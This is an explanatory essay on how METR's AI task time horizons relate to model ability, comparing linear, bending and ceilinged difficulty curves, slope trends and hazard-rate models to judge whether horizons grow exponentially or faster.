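# Whether steady growth in AI ability makes task time horizons grow exponentially or faster

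## Ability, difficulty and time horizon: the quantities involved

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person takes to complete the task successfully. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) puts the horizon of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at 2 seconds and that of OpenAI's o3, from 2025, at about 110 minutes. Horizons have since grown so long that METR warns on its public chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

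Forecasters extend this series into the future, and the right way to extend it depends on how ability translates into task length. If each year's best AI improves on last year's by the same step in the log-odds of success, the tasks it can do half the time might take 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours in successive years, or 1, 2, 6 and 40 hours. Which series follows depends on how much harder a long task is for an AI than a short one.

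### Log-odds

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an AI that completes a task in 80% of its attempts has odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of the odds. A 50% chance has a logit of 0, an 80% chance 1.39, a 90% chance 2.20 and a 99% chance 4.60. Chances below 50% have negative logits, so a 20% chance has a logit of −1.39.

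Percentages measure improvement poorly because they bunch up near 0% and 100%. Going from 90% to 99% adds only nine percentage points, but it cuts failures from one in ten to one in a hundred. On the logit scale, it is a bigger step (2.40) than going from 50% to 80% (1.39). If successive AI models gain one logit a year on some task, their odds of success multiply by about 2.7 each year. Starting from 50%, their success rate rises to 73%, 88%, 95% and then 98%. "Steady growth in ability" refers to the linear rise in logits, which continues even as the percentages level off.

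### Item response theory

Success on one task is not yet a measure of ability in general. Examiners have the same trouble with students. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, gives the example of 200 students who sit a maths exam of 50 questions: the raw percentage of correct answers depends on which questions happened to be on the paper. Item response theory, the body of statistics behind much educational testing, gets round this by giving every student one number for ability and every question one number for difficulty, and fitting all of them together to the table of right and wrong answers. Put AIs in place of students and tasks in place of questions, and the simplest version is

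logit of success = ability of the AI − difficulty of the task.

When ability equals difficulty, the logit is 0 and the AI succeeds half the time. It succeeds 80% of the time when its ability exceeds the difficulty by 1.39, and 20% of the time when its ability falls short by 1.39. Plotting the chance of success against ability minus difficulty gives an S-shaped (logistic) curve.

A richer version multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty by a number for each task, its discrimination, which sets how sharply the task separates strong AIs from weak ones. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) fits this version to AI results from several benchmarks. The simple version, which uses the same discrimination, or steepness, for every task, is the Rasch model. It is the natural model for studying steady growth because a gain of one unit of ability adds one logit on every task, whichever AI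 makes the gain. If steepness varied between tasks, a steady rise in ability would still raise the log-odds of success steadily on each task, but at different rates, so "one logit a year" would no longer describe the AI as a whole.

The resulting scale has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the differences between ability and difficulty. We also can't infer from an ability of 3.2 what the AI could do in an office. The research group Epoch AI accepts these limits in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which is built on item response theory, and in return can combine many benchmarks into one number. METR instead tied its scale to the time humans take to complete tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, regard this as METR's key idea and point to the Lexile Framework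 for reading as an older example of a similar approach.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The measurement starts with a set of tasks that people have timed. The original set had 170 tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person 3 seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and rewriting a program for testing trading strategies so that it runs about thirty times faster on a graphics processor takes 8 hours. METR's staff and contractors made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average suited to times that vary by multiples. Where METR had no usable attempts, researchers estimated the time. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29% of the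 228 tasks in the current set have times estimated by an expert.

Next, each AI attempts each task about eight times on a computer where it can run commands and write code. An automatic scorer marks every attempt as a success or a failure, regardless of how long the AI took.

METR then fits an equation to each AI's results:

logit of success = slope × (log of the AI's horizon − log of the task's human time).

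The equation has two unknowns for each AI, the horizon and the slope. Fitting it means finding the pair of values that makes the observed successes and failures most likely. With logarithms to base 2, the slope is the number of logits by which the AI's success rate falls each time the human time doubles. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI has a horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.6. On one-hour tasks the bracket is zero, so the AI succeeds half the time. Its success rate is 65% (0.6 logits) on 30-minute tasks and 35% (−0.6 logits) on two-hour tasks. It reaches 80% on tasks of about 12 minutes, so its 50% horizon is about five times its 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues typically found a gap of this size.

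On its website, METR corrects two common misreadings of time horizons. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long the AI works alone. An AI is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. The horizon is also an average over tasks that can differ greatly in difficulty even when they are equally long, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the AI has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

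The fit does not use an AI's release date. Nguyen and Fithian stress that any regular growth in horizons over the years is a pattern in the results, not a consequence of the equation.

### Difficulty as the logarithm of human time

METR's equation resembles item response theory, in which statisticians infer a task's difficulty from which AIs fail it. Kwa and colleagues explain in an appendix that they instead define difficulty as the logarithm of the time humans take, and estimate only the AI's parameters. An AI's ability is then the logarithm of its time horizon. The slope also belongs to the AI, rather than to the task as in the standard version.

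They did this for practical reasons, because each AI's horizon can then be estimated independently of how other AIs did, the result is already in minutes or hours, and there are fewer unknowns to fit, since tasks far outnumber AIs. The data may not support even a separate slope for each AI. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry compared a shared slope for all AIs with a range of other curves, and the shared slope best predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with METR's original version, and the shared slope did better on 11 of 12 measures.

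With a shared slope, METR's equation is a Rasch model in which each task's difficulty is fixed in advance as the slope times the base-2 logarithm of its human time in minutes. At a slope of 0.6, a one-minute task has difficulty 0, a two-minute task 0.6, a one-hour task about 3.5 and an eight-hour task about 5.3. Every doubling of length adds 0.6, so going from one-minute to two-minute tasks requires the same increase in ability as going from one-month to two-month tasks.

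That is a strong assumption about the world, and it settles the question of growth before any evidence comes in. If ability is the logarithm of the horizon (up to a constant multiple), then saying that ability rises steadily is the same as saying that the horizon doubles at a steady pace. To answer the question with evidence, we need to measure difficulty for AIs separately from human time, and then find the average difficulty of tasks at each length. Let x be the base-2 logarithm of human time, so that each increase of 1 in x doubles the time, and let D(x) be the average difficulty for AI of tasks at that length. METR's method makes this difficulty–duration curve a straight line by definition. The curve might actually bend, and Barry concedes that human time is "a very imperfect proxy" for difficulty.

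Both 2026 papers loosen the assumption. Liu and colleagues estimate difficulties from AI results alone, and only afterwards compare them with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian fit a flexible curve relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time.

### Exponential, superexponential, divergent

The horizon grows exponentially when its doubling time, the calendar time it takes to double, stays constant. It grows superexponentially when the doubling time keeps shrinking. In finite-time divergence, a kind of superexponential growth, the doubling time shrinks so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, and the horizon becomes infinite at a definite date. The table gives an invented series for each of the three, all starting from a horizon of one hour.

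| Growth of the horizon | Months taken by successive doublings | Reaches 32 hours | Reaches 1,024 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, … | month 60 | month 120 |
| Superexponential, no divergence | 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4, … | month 27 | month 35 |
| Finite-time divergence | 12, 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75, … | month 23 | just before month 24 |

In the middle row, the nth doubling takes 12/n months. The doublings keep getting faster, but their total duration has no upper limit, so the horizon is finite on every date. In the bottom row, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the durations add up to 24 months and the horizon diverges at month 24. The horizon also diverges at a finite date if every doubling takes any other fixed percentage less time than the last, and a smaller percentage makes that date later. The first two doublings are the same in both rows, so an observer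 at month 18 could not tell the two rows apart.

An infinite time horizon means that the AI's success rate stays at 50% or above however long the task would take a person. Kwa and colleagues point out that such an AI need not be arbitrarily capable, since it could still fail at tasks that no human expert can do, and at up to half of those that experts can.

### What hangs on the difference

Errors in today's horizon affect a forecast much less than errors in the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's o1, whose horizon they put at 39 minutes. Going from there to one month of work (167 hours) takes eight doublings, or about 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. If o1's true horizon were half as long, a one-month horizon would arrive 0.6 years later, but if each doubling took twice as long, it would arrive 4.8 years later.

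If the doubling time changes along the way, forecast dates shift by a similar amount, and the shift is larger for longer horizons. Moss fitted several growth curves to METR's results, and they matched the existing data about equally well. On average, the curve with a constant doubling time reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028, and a simple superexponential curve reaches it ten months sooner, in November 2027. For tasks that would take a person 125 years, the average dates are July 2032 (range mid-2031 to late 2033) and December 2029 (range mid-2028 to early 2032). These ranges overlap, so even the gap of about two and a half years is uncertain.

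Moss assumed that average difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, so any acceleration in those fits must come from ability growing at an increasing rate. Steady growth in ability could produce the same horizons if the curve of difficulty against duration flattens for long tasks.

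## The algebra: when a steady rise in ability gives a constant doubling time

An AI's horizon is the task length at which average difficulty equals its ability. The difficulty–duration curve D(x) therefore gives the horizon for any level of ability, and its shape determines how the horizon grows as ability rises steadily.

### From ability to doubling time

Let a be the ability of the best AI at time t, in years, and let x be the base-2 logarithm of its horizon. Then

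a = D(x).

Tasks of equal length vary in difficulty, but this doesn't change the equation as long as the variation is symmetrical around D(x). The AI then loses as many successes on the harder tasks as it gains on the easier ones, so its average success rate at that length is still 50%.

Raising x by 1 doubles the horizon. For that, the AI needs enough extra ability to cover the extra difficulty of tasks twice as long, which is D(x + 1) − D(x). If ability rises by r units a year,

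years until the next doubling = [D(x + 1) − D(x)] / r.

With 0.6 units of difficulty per doubling and 1.2 units of ability a year, for example, the horizon doubles every six months.

The same relation holds from moment to moment, with the steepness of the curve in place of the full step. Write D′(x) for the steepness at x, meaning the difficulty that each doubling adds at around that length. Differentiating a = D(x) with respect to time gives

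r = D′(x) × doublings per year,

so the horizon gains r/D′(x) doublings a year, and its doubling time is D′(x)/r years.

If r is constant, the doubling time changes only when the steepness of D changes. If D is a straight line, the doubling time is therefore constant and the horizon grows exponentially. If D bends downward (is concave), each doubling adds less difficulty than the one before, so the doubling time shrinks and growth is superexponential. If D bends upward, each doubling adds more difficulty and takes longer, so growth is slower than exponential.

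Nguyen and Fithian use an equation of this form. To get the logarithm of the horizon, they divide the AI's ability by the shared slope and apply the inverse of their fitted curve. Liu and colleagues take it from earlier scaling studies that ability rises linearly over time, and from METR that the horizon grows exponentially. They deduce that difficulty must be linear in the logarithm of human time. Any two of these three properties (steady ability growth, a straight D and a constant doubling time) imply the third. A constant doubling time is therefore evidence for a straight D only if there is separate evidence that ability rose steadily.

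### Why divergence needs a ceiling

Ability that rises at a steady rate is finite on every date. If D eventually climbs past every level, however slowly, some task length will always be hard enough to hold the AI to 50%, so the horizon stays finite. The horizon can become infinite only if D has a ceiling, a level L that average difficulty approaches but never passes as tasks get longer. Starting from a horizon at x, the AI reaches L after [L − D(x)]/r years, and from then on it succeeds more than half the time at every length.

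A curve can bend downward everywhere and still have no ceiling, as the square root and the logarithm do. But the rule that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last implies a ceiling, because with steady ability growth, all the remaining doublings together require only ten times the gain in ability that the next one requires.

Horizons at higher success rates diverge later. An 80% success rate requires ability to exceed difficulty by 1.39, so today's 80% horizon equals the 50% horizon from 1.39/r years ago, whatever the shape of D. This lag is longer if tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, but it stays constant if they vary by the same amount at every length.

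### Four curves compared

An invented example shows how much the shape of the difficulty curve matters. Here x is the number of doublings in task length above one hour, so x = 0 is one hour and x = 3 is eight hours. Ability starts at 0 and rises by 2 units a year. The four difficulty curves below all start at 0 with a steepness of 1, so the doubling time starts at six months in every case.

| Difficulty curve | Doublings after t years | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
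|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = x | 2t | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| D = 2(√(1+x) − 1) | t² + 2t | 3 | 8 | 15 | 24 | 35 |
| D = 10x/(10+x) | 10t/(5−t) | 2.5 | 6.7 | 15 | 40 | infinite |
| D = x + x²/4 | 2(√(1+2t) − 1) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4 | 4.6 |

The second column comes from setting D equal to the ability reached, 2t, and solving for x. For the square-root curve, 2t = 2(√(1+x) − 1) gives √(1+x) = 1 + t, so x = t² + 2t.

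After three years, the straight line gives a horizon of 64 hours and the upward-bending curve gives about 10 hours. The square-root curve and 10x/(10+x) both give 15 doublings, or 32,768 hours, which is about 16 years of full-time work. But 10x/(10+x) stays below 10, so its horizon becomes infinite when ability reaches 10 at the end of year five. The square-root curve has no ceiling, so its horizon is finite on every date, even though its doubling time keeps shrinking.

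For the first three years, the horizon that will diverge is behind the one that won't, so someone who took early acceleration as a sign of coming divergence would pick the wrong curve. Whether a ceiling exists depends on how hard tasks are at lengths far beyond any that AIs have attempted, so measuring D over a limited range can't settle it. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why the roughly straight relationship found so far should hold for tasks longer than the current ones, which run up to 30 hours. They think unusually flat or steep stretches are possible.

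The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons gives some evidence about the shape of D. In the example, the 80% horizon runs about eight months behind the 50% horizon. With the straight line, the 80% horizon is always shorter by a factor of 2.6. With 10x/(10+x), the factor is 3.6 after one year and 86 after three, because the 50% horizon doubles many more times in the preceding eight months. So if ability rose steadily, a flattening D would make the gap widen.

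### If ability growth speeds up or slows down

The doubling time is D′(x)/r at every moment, even when r changes. It can shrink because the curve gets flatter or because ability grows faster, and one can't tell which from the horizons alone. For example, if the curve is the straight line D = x and ability follows t² + 2t, growing at 2 units a year at the start and 8 units a year after three years, the horizon matches the square-root row of the table exactly. If ability follows 10t/(5−t) instead, the same line reproduces the diverging row. For any rising series of horizons, one can choose the difficulty curve freely and find a path of ability that fits, or choose the path of ability and find a curve that fits.

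Moss's quadratic fit, with its straight D and accelerating ability, is one such pairing. If ability growth instead slows at the same pace as D flattens, the two effects cancel and the doubling time stays constant. Years of exponential growth in horizons therefore don't rule out a flattening D.

Success rates at other task lengths can distinguish the two explanations. In the example, both explanations give a horizon of 32,768 hours after three years. On tasks of 2,048 hours, which are four doublings shorter, the AI succeeds 98% of the time if D is straight and ability has accelerated, but only 74% of the time if ability has risen steadily and D has flattened, because the shorter tasks are then nearly as hard as the 32,768-hour tasks.

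The distinction matters for forecasting because the two causes could end for different reasons. Faster growth in ability depends on what AI developers do, and might end if they run short of money or computing power. A flat stretch of D is a property of the tasks, so it would be there for any AI that reached it.

### When the slope changes from one AI to the next

So far every AI has had the same slope. METR's original equation gives each AI its own, and a trend in slopes would be another route to superexponential growth. On a one-hour task, that equation reduces to

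logit of success = slope × doublings by which the horizon exceeds one hour,

so the horizon, in doublings above one hour, is the logit on one-hour tasks divided by the slope. Suppose that successive AIs gain a steady 2 logits a year on one-hour tasks. With a slope fixed at 1, the horizon gains two doublings a year and growth is exponential. If the slope instead falls from 1 by 0.2 each year, the horizon is 2t/(1 − t/5) doublings, which is the diverging row of the table again. If the slope follows 2/(2 + t), which keeps falling but never reaches zero, the result is the square-root row. Progress on a one-hour task looks the same in all three cases, and anyone who watched only that task would see nothing unusual.

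A falling slope means AIs are improving faster on long tasks than on short ones. In the diverging case, they gain 2 logits a year on one-hour tasks but 4 logits a year on 1,024-hour tasks. The 50% horizon becomes infinite when the slope reaches zero.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a blog post, makes the same point about the zero slope and finds it implausible that task length would stop mattering altogether. It proposes a different measure, the task length at which an AI's fitted success curve crosses that of the people METR timed. This crossing point can go to infinity much sooner, because the AI's slope only has to fall to the human slope rather than to zero. The post puts the slopes at 0.58 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 0.40 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.38 for the humans. The crossing point is 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 444 billion minutes for Claude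 Opus 4.5. The post warns against reading much into the second number, since tiny errors in either slope change it enormously when the slopes are nearly equal. METR has also said that its human testers had weak incentives to finish long tasks, which would make the human curve easier to beat.

The evidence that slopes are falling is thin. The trend in the post is noisy, with an R² of about 0.3 even when the data are limited to OpenAI's models and exclude the oldest ones. A commenter objects that the ratio of the 50% to the 80% horizon shows no consistent pattern. At a slope of s, the two horizons are 1.39/s doublings apart, so the ratio should rise as the slope falls. The commenter gives ratios of 5.5 for GPT-4, 6.8 for o1, 4.4 for o3 and 5.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, though Claude Opus 4.5 is much higher at 10.6. The author replies that a regression on OpenAI's models finds a significant trend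 (p of about 0.04, one-sided), but this is weak support because the result depends heavily on which models are included.

Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that the 80% horizon had doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207 days, a difference well within the margin of error. Ududec, in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk on the METR results, treats the similarity as a puzzle because 80% reliability might seem much harder to achieve and so slower to improve. If the slope is the same for every AI, the two horizons always differ by the same factor, so they must double at the same rate. This doesn't explain why the slope stayed so stable while horizons grew from seconds to nearly two hours.

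An AI's fitted slope also depends on its results on short tasks. For METR's note on modelling assumptions, Barry altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this could only improve its record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. Occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Some of the apparent drop in slope for Claude Opus 4.5 may have the same cause, because the blog post finds that it was slightly less reliable on short tasks than its predecessors. A shared slope also predicts held-out results best, so a falling slope is possible but not yet needed to explain the data.

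A flattening D can look like a falling slope. When METR fits a separate curve to each AI, the slope it finds is roughly the steepness of D near that AI's horizon, and stronger AIs would have their horizons on the flatter part. Weaker AIs' results on the same long tasks can distinguish the two explanations. If D is flat there, weaker AIs' success rates will also fall only slowly with length, though from a lower level. If the slope is instead a property of each AI, only the newer AIs will show the slow decline.

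### Whether ability has a scale of its own

The equation a = D(x) holds on more than one scale. If all abilities and difficulties are positive, squaring them leaves ability equal to difficulty at the same task lengths, so no horizon changes. But a steady rise in ability from 1 to 2, 3 and 4 becomes an accelerating rise from 1 to 4, 9 and 16. Other functions can make any rising series of abilities linear, or make D linear. If any scale were allowed, "steady growth in ability" would be compatible with every horizon curve.

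The Rasch model rules out most of these changes of scale, because a unit of ability has to add one logit on every task. Nguyen and Fithian, and Liu and colleagues, both note that scales from item response theory are free only up to an affine transformation, which means adding a constant, multiplying by a positive constant, or both. Such a change keeps straight lines straight and downward bends downward, so changing the units can't turn exponential growth into superexponential growth.

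Gregory Lewis made a more general objection in August 2026, in a critique that Nguyen and Fithian list among earlier work. He argues that AI capability has no good y-axis, meaning a scale on which each unit always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature. Without such a scale, one can't say that AI improved twice as much this year as last year. Test scores don't provide one. The equal steps in item response theory come from the logistic curve that the statistician assumed, and other S-shaped curves may fit about as well but would space the AIs differently. Even if the Rasch model fitted perfectly, its scale would measure the log-odds of passing those particular tasks, and capability in a wider sense could be almost any rising function of those log-odds.

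Lewis doesn't think measuring ability in hours solves the problem. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6 at 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the step between them would exceed all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, which he finds absurd. He suggests that exponential growth in horizons may reflect people more than AI. The time a person needs seems to rise exponentially as a task gets harder relative to that person's skill, so each equal step in an AI's ability would multiply the human time of the tasks it can complete.

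That suggestion is an argument for a straight D, if tasks that get steadily harder for people also get steadily harder for AIs. One of the people who built METR's benchmark gives a similar argument in the comments on *How to game the METR plot*, a blog post from December 2025. A task at one level of complexity often consists of several tasks from the level below, as buying groceries consists of driving to the shop, shopping and driving back. If each level contains the same number of tasks from the level below, each step up multiplies human time by that number. Whether horizons grow exponentially or faster depends on whether each step also adds the same difficulty for an AI, and neither argument shows that it does.

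### Test scores, horizons and human hours

The post itself, by the pseudonymous author shash42, raises a related worry about how much the horizon adds to an ordinary test score. shash42 calculated horizons from each AI's average benchmark score and the lengths of the tasks, assuming a slope of 0.7 for every AI and ignoring which tasks each had passed. The horizons still followed the exponential trend. The rise in the scores themselves looks much less dramatic. One commenter points out that o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 66%, 70% and 75%, while Opus 4.5 has about twice the horizon of GPT-5 and three times that of o3.

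This happens because of how METR chose its tasks. Their lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, as a METR employee explains in the comments, and average scores have risen at a roughly steady rate. Another commenter adds that if the spacing were perfectly even, one could estimate an AI's horizon by ordering the tasks from shortest to longest and counting until the fraction counted equalled the AI's score. Each equal gain in score would then add the same number of doublings to the horizon.

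shash42 goes too far in concluding from this that the trend emerges "almost tautologically" once METR assumes a logistic curve. The METR employee tried a different curve and still found exponential growth, and if scores had stalled for two years, horizons would have stalled too. But the observation does show that the horizon's growth depends on both how fast AIs pass tasks and the human times attached to those tasks, and that the human times make it exponential in hours.

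Nguyen and Fithian estimated abilities with a statistical model in which D can bend, then shifted and stretched those abilities to fit the logarithms of METR's horizons. The two series matched almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and the abilities were closer to METR's horizons than the model's own horizons were. METR's straight-line fit uses every task an AI attempted, so a bend in one part of D has little effect on it. If D does bend, METR's chart may track ability more closely than it tracks the true horizon. A straight line on the chart would then confirm that ability has grown steadily, but it would not show how the true horizon has grown.

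The best reply to Lewis is that hours of work and calendar dates don't depend on the test or on any scale for ability. Thomas Kwa, in a note for METR (2026) on the limits of the measure, describes the horizon as an amount of serial human labour. Relabelling ability therefore can't change whether the true horizon took less time to go from four hours to eight than from two to four. Nguyen and Fithian call using human time as a unit for ability "capability anchoring". It doesn't establish that an AI with twice the horizon is twice as capable, and Lewis is right to reject that reading, but a forecast of when AIs will complete month-long tasks doesn't depend on it.

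Human time is not a fixed unit, because it depends on who is timed. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a codebase's regular maintainers to fix the same issues. If contractors were slower by the same factor on every task, switching groups would shift every horizon by the same number of doublings and leave the shape of D unchanged. But if the factor depends on task length, switching groups could change the shape too. For example, a newcomer who has to spend two hours learning a codebase will be far slower than a maintainer on a ten-minute fix, but hardly slower on a month-long project.

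Kwa and colleagues suspect an effect of this kind in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues whose time estimates assume an engineer who already knows the code. Horizons measured on it doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for AIs from 2024. If the estimates are too low for the easy issues, they make the range of human times wider, so the same gain in ability produces more doublings of the horizon. Anyone making a claim about superexponential growth therefore has to specify whose task times they are using.

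The assumption that ability rises steadily also needs checking, but a single task can test it only while AIs sometimes pass and sometimes fail. If the log-odds of success rise by 2 logits a year, a task goes from a 2% success rate to 98% in about four years, and outside that window it gives almost no information. To track ability for longer, researchers have to link easy tasks to harder ones through AIs that have mixed results on both. They also have to assume that a logit gained on a one-minute task represents the same increase in ability as a logit gained on an eight-hour one.

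## Models of how long tasks fail, and the growth each one predicts

A longer task gives an AI more chances to go wrong. How those chances combine determines how fast difficulty rises with length, and so whether the difficulty–duration curve D is straight or bent.

### Steps that must all succeed

The simplest model treats a task as n steps. The AI gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and one wrong step fails the whole task. The chance of success is then pⁿ, which falls to one half at

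n = ln 2 / (−ln p).

The 50% horizon is 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 138 steps at p = 0.995, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

How the horizon grows depends on what counts as steady improvement in p. Suppose p starts at 0.98 and rises by half a percentage point a year. The horizon grows from 34 steps to 46, 69 and then 138 over the first three years, and becomes infinite after the fourth, when p reaches 1. This finite-time divergence depends on assuming that the AI removes its last errors as fast as its earlier ones. Measured in logits, the improvement accelerates. The first half-point adds 0.29 logits, the third adds 0.70, and the last would need an infinite gain.

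If the logit of p rises steadily instead, the error rate shrinks by about the same proportion each year, and D is almost a straight line. Starting from a horizon of one step, the first four doublings require increases of 0.88, 0.78, 0.74 and 0.71 logits. Later doublings each require about 0.69 (ln 2), so growth is exponential once p is high.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and use it to warn against reading too much into short benchmarks. Raising the horizon from 128 steps to 256 requires raising p from 99.46% to 99.73%, which would hardly show up on a test of single steps. Scores on short tasks can therefore flatten while horizons keep doubling.

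### Progress measured on one fixed task

The same formula links progress on any fixed task to the horizon if we treat the whole task as one step. If the AI succeeds on the task with probability P, its horizon is ln 2 / (−ln P) times the task's length. Each row of the table raises P by 3 logits.

| Logit on the fixed task | Success rate | Horizon, as a multiple of the task's length | Growth since the row above |
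|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.25% | 0.12 | |
| −3 | 4.7% | 0.23 | ×2.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 1 | ×4.4 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 14 | ×14 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 280 | ×20 |

Growth looks superexponential until the AI can do the task reliably, then settles into exponential growth by a factor of about 20 (e³) for every 3 logits. Someone who saw only the first four rows could easily mistake the temporary acceleration for the approach to a divergence.

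How much the horizon accelerates also depends on which task is used to measure progress. Halving an AI's error rate per step adds 0.7 logits on a task one-eighth as long as its current horizon, but 2.8 logits on a task eight times as long. Progress in logits therefore can't be steady on both. Steady progress on short tasks makes the horizon grow exponentially from the start, while steady progress on a task far out of reach makes the horizon accelerate until the AI catches up with that task. In the Rasch model, a unit of ability adds one logit on every task, so the step model and the Rasch model can't both be exactly right.

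### A constant hazard rate

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applies the step model to METR's results, with minutes of human time in place of steps. He proposes that each AI has a constant hazard rate, meaning every minute of human time brings the same chance of fatal failure if the AI hasn't already failed. Under this model, the AI's success rate falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. An AI with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. It doesn't matter how the task is divided, because six 10-minute parts carry the same total risk as one 60-minute part.

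On this account, the horizon doubles whenever the hazard rate halves. If the hazard rate halves every seven months, the 50% and 80% horizons both double every seven months, which would resolve Ududec's puzzle about why they grow at the same rate. The account doesn't explain why the hazard rate should halve at regular intervals.

Ord drew exponential decay curves over METR's charts for six AIs. His curves fit the data better than METR's for some AIs and worse for others. He made no formal comparison, and he prefers a constant hazard partly because it is simpler, since his curve has one adjustable number and METR's has two.

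More detailed predictions fit less well. Under a constant hazard rate, the 50% horizon should be 3.1 times the 80% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI in METR's original study, the horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a factor of about 4, which Ord considers within the margin of error. But the ratios given earlier for five other AIs also exceed 3.1, ranging from 4.4 to 10.6. A constant hazard rate also implies that success falls by 0.96 logits per doubling of length near the horizon. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average of roughly 0.6 in the original data, which means that AIs lose reliability with length more slowly than a constant hazard rate predicts.

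People depart much further from a constant hazard rate. Ord notes that METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. Under a constant hazard rate, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so the testers would have succeeded 6.25% of the time at 6 hours and 0.4% at 12. Ord states this rule but mistakenly gives the figures as 12.5% and 6.25%, so the gap is far larger than he suggests. This may be because people are better at correcting earlier mistakes. Ord also points out that the human curve pools testers of different ability. The weaker testers account for most of the early failures, so the pooled curve would flatten even if each person had a constant hazard rate.

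### Hazard rates that fall with length

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, posted in February 2026, Ord gives up the constant hazard rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying failures over time:

chance of success = exp(−(λt)ᵏ),

where t is human time, λ sets the overall level of hazard, and k sets how the hazard changes with length. The hazard is constant if k = 1, rises if k is larger and falls if k is smaller. A curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well, but what persuaded Ord was that k came out significantly below 1 for every AI. He puts the typical value at about 0.6 for AIs and 0.37 for people.

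These values agree well with the slopes from METR's method. Near the horizon, a Weibull curve falls by 0.96k logits per doubling of task length, which is 0.58 for AIs and 0.36 for people. The table compares predicted success rates for AIs that share the same 50% horizon.

| Task length, as a multiple of the 50% horizon | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Weibull, k = 0.37 | METR's logistic curve, slope 0.6 |
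|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 92% | 82% | 73% | 86% |
| 2 | 25% | 35% | 41% | 35% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 9% | 22% | 14% |
| 64 | almost 0% | 0.02% | 4% | 2.7% |

The Weibull curve for AIs and METR's logistic curve are almost identical near the horizon, and they fit METR's data almost equally well. Ord reports that the logistic curve fits slightly better. In METR's comparison on held-out tasks, the Weibull curve did about as well as METR's original logistic curve. After a rough correction for errors in the human times, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is 7 hours 38 minutes with the logistic curve and 6 hours 49 minutes with the Weibull curve. The curves differ much more at high reliability. Ord finds that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve does.

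A hazard rate that falls with task length does not by itself make the horizon grow superexponentially. If k stays fixed, the horizon doubles whenever λ halves, as it does with a constant hazard rate. But each doubling requires less improvement on short tasks, about 0.42 logits at k = 0.6 instead of 0.69. The horizon becomes infinite only if the total hazard over an unlimited length levels off below ln 2 (about 0.69). In the Weibull curve, the total hazard is (λt)ᵏ, which grows without limit for any positive k, so every horizon is finite.

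If k tended to fall from one AI to the next, time horizons would grow superexponentially, for the same reason as with the falling slopes discussed earlier. Ord sees little change in k as AIs have improved, and attributes their progress to λ. He had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to be an exception, because its 80% horizon was short relative to its 50% horizon. He is puzzled that its k turned out to be similar to that of other AIs, though he warns that the estimates for any single AI are noisy.

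The data also don't fully support the title of Ord's post. METR records whether an AI passed each task, not when it failed, so the falling hazard comes from comparing tasks of different lengths. As Ord warned in 2025, a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce this fall even if the AI's hazard were constant within every task. Tasks with a high hazard per minute contribute most of the failures at short lengths, while success at long lengths comes mainly from tasks with a low hazard. A k below 1 is therefore weak evidence that AIs become less likely to fail per minute as they work, or that they recover from mistakes.

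### What determines the hazard

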